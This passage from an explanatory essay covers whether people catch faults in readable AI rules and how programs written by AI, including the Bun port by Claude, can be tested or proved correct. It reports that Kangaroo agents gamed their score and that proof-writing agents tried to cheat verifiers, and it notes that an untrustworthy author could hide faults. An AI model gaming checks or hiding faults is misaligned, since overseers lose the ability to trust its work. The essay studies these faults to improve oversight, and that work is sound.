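*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents might use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, though Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown. The suggestion came from experiments in which an agent struggled against an opponent that followed the ball only when the ball was approaching. People can therefore find such a fault without a readable rule, by changing the conditions and watching what happens. The tree showed the dependence on the paddle in a normal game, where the play looked fine.

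Other faults are easier to see by watching the agent play. In the game Kangaroo, agents earned high scores by punching monkeys on the bottom floor instead of climbing up to rescue a baby kangaroo. Anyone watching could have seen this, but the score did not show it.

People had decided beforehand what the terms in the Pong tree meant, as they had with "prior offences" in the CORELS rules. Delfosse and colleagues took the list of objects from the game's memory, so "enemy" really meant the opponent's paddle.

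### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Researchers found these faults by examining models they had helped to build or study. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model also helps ordinary people notice mistakes. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

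Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The simpler version of the formula started with a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other version used eight facts about the apartment. Both gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model.

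The main test of whether people noticed mistakes used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, making it far too high. The table shows whether people who saw the formula corrected this error more or less than those who did not.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
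| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices close to the US median | Corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Corrected the error less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The effects were modest, but they went in the opposite direction from what supporters of readable models would expect. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.35 in the second and in the unwarned half of the fourth. A less strange apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, produced no significant difference in how far people moved away from the model's prediction.

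People who saw the two-part formula were much better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed the odd number of bathrooms. The effect could also have arisen because people in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, and those who could work out the high figure from the formula then stayed close to it. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the effect remained, which favours the first explanation. The warning also helped people correct the error whether or not they could see the formula.

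These results come from one kind of model and from people who were not experts on property. They still cast serious doubt on the assumption that showing a rule next to each decision will help people catch the rule's mistakes.

### Rules that people can follow

A reader has to understand a rule before they can judge it. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues measured how well people understood short programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. They analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one Prolog course. Each student saw four programs that defined family relations, all under the uninformative name `p`, and answered seven questions about each. The students also had to say what `p` meant.

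| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Average score with a correct name | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who worked out what a program meant answered more questions correctly. This doesn't prove that finding a name helps, since a student who understands a program is likely to do well at both naming it and answering questions about it. But in a pilot study, some students wrote meaningful names on their question sheets before anyone asked them to, which suggests that they found names useful.

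The table also shows that a short program can be hard to understand. Students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on great-grandparent, the longest program, which had eight rules in its full version. They averaged about 4.2 on ancestor, which had at most four. The definition of ancestor refers to itself: someone is your ancestor if they are your parent or the parent of one of your ancestors. Everyone saw the programs in the same order, with ancestor last, so tiredness may explain some of the difference, and practice may have helped with great-grandparent.

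Some students saw versions with an extra definition for "parent", which cut great-grandparent from eight rules to three. The extra definition had surprisingly little effect. The clearest benefit appeared when the programs used meaningless names and students had to name `p` after answering the questions, but even there the evidence was weak (the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, was 0.09).

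In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictional chemistry. People who could not work out the relation from examples could still apply the rule that a machine had learned.

Machine-learned rules can also confuse people. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different appearance. From an online sample of 90 people, they selected 58 with average scores on a first test. Half then practised with explanations in words and pictures, based on machine-learned rules. The other half practised on similar positions and saw only which moves were right.

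The explanations helped people with positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028), where the rule was to find a move that leaves the player with two ways to win and the opponent with none. People who received the explanations got worse at positions that took three moves to win (p = 0.005). The explanations made no clear difference for positions that took one move, probably because looking for the winning move is as easy as applying a rule.

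Ai and colleagues think the rule for three moves was too long to learn. It had seven parts when written out in full, while participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggested that people in the online sample could handle about two. Participants may have remembered a fragment of the rule and applied it badly.

The evidence for harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence for benefit. Since the researchers compared three kinds of position, a cautious reader might require p to be below about 0.017, a third of the usual 0.05, and only the result showing harm would meet that threshold. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent benefit or harm. The final test required people to remember the rules, whereas someone who reviews a program can keep it open and run it.

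### What the reader is looking for

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who ran the experiments on apartments, also found their model's fault by reading it, although their results seem to conflict with the cases of asthma and Pong. They saw that the formula added a large amount for every bathroom, regardless of the rest of the apartment, and used this to invent the apartment with three bathrooms. They write that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula helped experts who were looking for a case where it would fail, but hindered members of the public who were trying to price one apartment.

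Under Skalse's proposal, people check a program once and then rely on it, so reviewers would do what these experts did. A nurse who sees a rule beside every recommendation is in a situation more like the participants'. For people in that situation, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having the system flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until someone wants to see them. Their experiments offer some support for the first two ideas but did not test the third.

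Whether a reader finds a fault also depends on the kind of fault. The asthma rule was a single line that made a strange claim, so a reader could object to it without knowing how the rest of the model worked. The apartment formula's fault was that it lacked any connection between bathrooms and bedrooms, and a reader can easily overlook an omission. Everyone knows that the ball matters in Pong, so the researchers noticed that it was missing from the agent's decision. In a less familiar subject, a reviewer would probably do better to list what the rule should take into account before reading it.

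None of these human experiments asked people to find a fault in a program that a language model had written. The experiments by Muggleton and colleagues and by Ai and colleagues tested whether people could apply a rule, which someone can do perfectly even if the rule is wrong. The ten practitioners who rated AutoSpec's rules as easy to correct already knew the right answer in every case. The best evidence that people can find faults by reading rules therefore comes from a few cases in which people who knew the subject read short rules and could investigate what looked wrong.

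The faults in those cases were also accidents. An untrustworthy author who wanted to keep the asthma rule could have split it into several conditions about inhalers, past prescriptions and visits to a lung specialist. Each condition might look reasonable to a doctor, and none would contain the word "asthma".

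## What can be checked when a rule is too long to read

The people who noticed the asthma rule had a single line to read. AI systems now write programs for real use that are far too long for anyone to read in full. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the software Bun, had Anthropic's Claude translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude and finished the translation in 11 days, adding just over a million lines. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.)

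Bun now has about 780,000 lines of Rust. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 3,900 hours, or about two working years, to read them. Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, but mainly checked that the process producing it was working. By July, Willison (2026) had found the names of Rust source files inside a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

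Making a program shorter doesn't always make it easier to read. Both of these lines of Python test whether y is a leap year:

```
y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
y % (4 if y % 25 else 16) == 0
```

The first states the calendar's rule: every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400. The second always gives the same answer, but neither 100 nor 400 appears in it, and a reader has to work out why 25 and 16 work instead. The shortest possible program for some data is an extreme case. It can't contain any pattern that would let someone shorten it, so it loses helpful names and repeated structure, and its text looks almost random. A search that favours short programs, like AlexNot's, could therefore produce less readable ones if someone pushed it to its limit.

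### Tests, partial reading and searches

Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, and Sumner merged the translation only when it passed all of them. Bun's developers now also test its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, around the clock on computer-generated inputs. The generator tracks which code each input reaches and builds further inputs from those that reach new code. By July the parsers had run 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes.

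People can run a neural network on generated inputs too, so testing gives explicit rules only a small advantage. Testing also misses rare faults. If a program misbehaves on just one of the 2⁶⁴ values that a 64-bit number can take, 100 billion random tests have about a 1 in 180 million chance of finding it. An author who wanted to hide a fault could make it occur only on such a value.

Reviewers can read a long program in parts. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change to Bun, seeing only the changed lines and looking for reasons they were wrong. They caught a mistake that would have made the program free the same memory twice. But a line that looks right on its own can still be wrong. One line in the Zig version added a file to a list and checked the result, all inside an `assert`. The Rust version looked nearly the same but used `debug_assert!`, which Rust deletes, along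 with everything inside it, when it builds a program for release, so the released program never added the file. Sumner counts 19 features that worked before the translation and then broke, and traces most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The developers have fixed all 19.

People can also search an explicit program for dangerous operations. Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, unless the programmer marks that code `unsafe`. A text search for this word finds about 13,000 uses in Bun, covering about 27,000 lines. Reading those lines at 200 an hour would take 135 hours, instead of 3,900 for the whole program. Neither Zig nor a neural network has such a word. The search helps find only the kinds of fault that the compiler checks for, so it would not have found the missing file.

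### A proof about a medical adviser

Tests and searches leave most of a program's behaviour unchecked, but a proof can cover every input. Checking the simplest version of Skalse's medical program for homeopathy takes only a look at its list of treatments. Suppose, though, that one rule can repeat a treatment from the patient's record:

```
1. recommend antihistamine  if the patient has hay fever
2. recommend rest           if the patient has a cold
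3. recommend T              if T helped the patient before
                            and T is approved

approved: antihistamine, rest, paracetamol
```

The program recommends a treatment only if one of these rules applies. To prove that the program never recommends homeopathy, a computer assumes that it does so for some patient P and looks for a contradiction. Under that assumption, one of the three rules must have produced the recommendation.

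- Rule 1 recommends only antihistamine, which is not homeopathy.
- Rule 2 recommends only rest, which is not homeopathy.
- Rule 3 could recommend homeopathy only if it were approved, and it isn't on the list.

Every case contradicts the program, so P cannot exist. This three-step proof covers every possible patient, and a computer could check 100,000 rules in the same way, even if nobody had read them.

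If someone later adds a line that approves any treatment licensed abroad, the third case no longer leads to a contradiction. The failed proof then shows that a patient recorded as having been helped by homeopathy would get the wrong advice if another country licenses it. Even a successful proof would not cover a homeopathic pill listed under another name.

### What no checker can do

Proofs can take far longer than this. If a property depends on how 300 yes-or-no conditions combine, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cases like this make verification NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks. Logic programs are often easy to verify in practice because most conditions don't affect the property. For example, the proof about the adviser didn't depend on who has hay fever.

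General-purpose languages such as Python and Rust face a stricter limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. To see why, suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program ever recommends homeopathy. Take any program Q, switch off its outputs, and build a new program:

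```
run Q
recommend homeopathy
```

The new program recommends homeopathy only if Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

People can still prove things about particular programs. A cautious buyer could accept only programs that come with a proof, which the author would have to find. But this can be very hard even for short programs. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop if they find any. Proving that this program never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

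In principle, neural networks have an advantage here. A network that computes its output in a single pass always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. A checker could eventually settle any precise question about its outputs, but might take impossibly long.

### Trees that a computer can verify

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoided some of this difficulty by turning trained networks into decision trees. In their method, a tree plays the game, and the network supplies the move it would have made in each position. The method then fits a new tree to all the moves collected so far, giving more weight to positions where a wrong move matters most, and repeats.

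For Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, points out that people can't work through such deep trees themselves, but a computer can still verify them. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the ball and paddle could shift before the player's move changed, which took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five positions. On a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth, even though it was computing a less precise answer. Network verifiers have improved greatly since then, so these times don't measure the gap today.

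Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node decision tree, extracted from a neural network, would never miss the ball in a simpler version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but verification revealed a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed. They repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, then proved that it never loses. Each verification took under five seconds. The original network had handled this position correctly, so extracting the tree had introduced the fault, but they had no way of knowing whether the network would fail from another position.

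The proof depended on an exact description of how the ball moves, which was available for the simple game but not for the real one. For another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the proof that the pole would stay up covered only the first ten steps and assumed simplified physics.

### Tegmark's proposal

The physicist Max Tegmark wants to make proof the basis of AI safety. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that guardrails that only try to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that harms such as a designed pandemic should be made impossible. People would write a specification, and a powerful AI would produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets it. The tool and the proof might be too long for anyone to understand, but checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. People would need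 to understand only the specification and the checker.

If the AI could not write the tool, developers would train a neural network to do the task and have another AI extract what the network had learned as code. Tegmark's example is a small network that learned to add binary numbers. An automatic method similar to MIPS turned the network into a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that were not in the network's training data.

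Tegmark expects that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, and that people would need proofs only about the much smaller part that stores algorithms. But wrong facts can also do harm. For example, a proof that a medical program looks up doses correctly doesn't show that the doses in its database are right.

### How often AI can write verified programs

Tegmark and other researchers tested whether language models could write programs and prove them correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models thousands of specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, three languages for writing verified software. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing whole repositories, collections of code whose parts depend on one another, and proving them correct. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code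 Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) used many copies of Claude Fable 5 to prove or refute statements about existing programs.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny | Write a program and prove it correct | At least one model solved 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Verus | The same | At least one model solved 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | The same | At least one model solved 27% |
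| Ye and colleagues | Write and prove 43 repositories in Lean | The best agent completed 27 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, short programs | Prove or refute 189 statements in Lean | The system settled all 189 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, translated Rust programs | Prove 2,000 harder statements, with 30 minutes for each | The system proved 52.7% |

Progress has been fast. In 2025 the nine models together solved only about a quarter of the same 189 tasks in Lean, but they had to write the programs as well as the proofs. The 52.7% may understate what the newer system can do, because the researchers deliberately requested some false statements, which nobody can prove.

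Whole repositories are harder to verify. The best agent in the test by Ye and colleagues, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but in ten repositories no agent proved them all. Newer models will probably do better. The typical program was also tiny compared with Bun. The median was 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, about 17 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, Bun would need some 13 million lines of proof. People wouldn't have to read the proof, but they would still have to specify what Bun should do.

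Requiring a proof can also change the program. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. That could suit a buyer who cares more about safety than speed. Agents also tried to cheat, and about 14% of GPT-5.5's remaining failures were attempts that the researchers' safeguards rejected for this reason. Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by fixing each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover can't substitute an easier one.

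### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A verifier can accept a program without proving anything useful about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 with an existing method for generating verified Python. On one set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what their output should be, so the verifier had proved little more about these than that they were well formed and would finish.

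Even a stated property can be too weak. If a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes. Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system, which rejects any program that isn't tied to a written specification. About 11% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 15% failed on another. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

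A computer can find some of these mistakes. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors. But this can't reveal a consistent specification that describes the wrong behavior, so people still reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand, about 63 for each repository. Verification therefore moves the need for reading from the program to the specification, where readers may miss faults as they do in short rules.

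Critics of Tegmark's proposal think this problem is much worse outside software. To prove that an AI will never help anyone start a pandemic, people would need a mathematical definition of helping and an accurate model of biology, laboratories and human behaviour. A proof holds only for the model it uses, and nobody has one that accurate. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) similarly argues that if people could define correctness precisely for a task, they probably wouldn't need a neural network to do it.

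It is often easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one, so that last point is too strong. Anyone can define a sorted list without knowing a fast way to sort. People can also specify one important property without specifying the whole task, such as that an adviser never recommends homeopathy. But the critics are right about Tegmark's most ambitious examples. The successes so far have been in software and simple games, where people can write down exactly what counts as a failure, and no comparable definition exists for a pandemic.

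### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also verify a network without first extracting a rule from it, and they hold a yearly competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 entrants but still describe the verification of networks as an open problem. A typical task is to prove that a network gives an image the same label when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to a single original.

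Most of the tools calculate limits on a network's output. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer of a network calculates

`y₁ = x₁ + x₂` and `y₂ = x₁ − x₂`

Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that stores only the two ranges must allow for anything from −4 to 4. Such errors grow from layer to layer, until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Better methods track how the values depend on one another, or split the problem into smaller cases, but this takes more memory and time.

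Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split verification across two graphics processors. They completed a proof for a network that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. They also calculated limits for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, so errors had little chance to build up. Such limits may also be too loose to complete a proof.

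Explicit programs are not ahead on every measure, since a network verifier can process a billion weights, while the typical verified program in the repositories had 65 lines. The advantage of programs is that people can prove more general claims about them. The proof for the addition program covers all numbers, and a proof about a sorting program can cover lists of any length. Researchers have comparably general proofs mainly for tiny networks, such as those Hara and Watanabe trained on family relations.

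The gap is widest for language models. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs may have to try all of them, unless people restrict the inputs to a form they can describe mathematically. The same would be true of a program if nobody could see its code. But someone with the code can divide the inputs into a few cases, as in the proof about the adviser, whereas nobody knows how to do this with the weights of a large language model. For now, a developer who needs a guarantee has to prove it about a program around the model, such as a guard that blocks certain actions whatever the model proposes.
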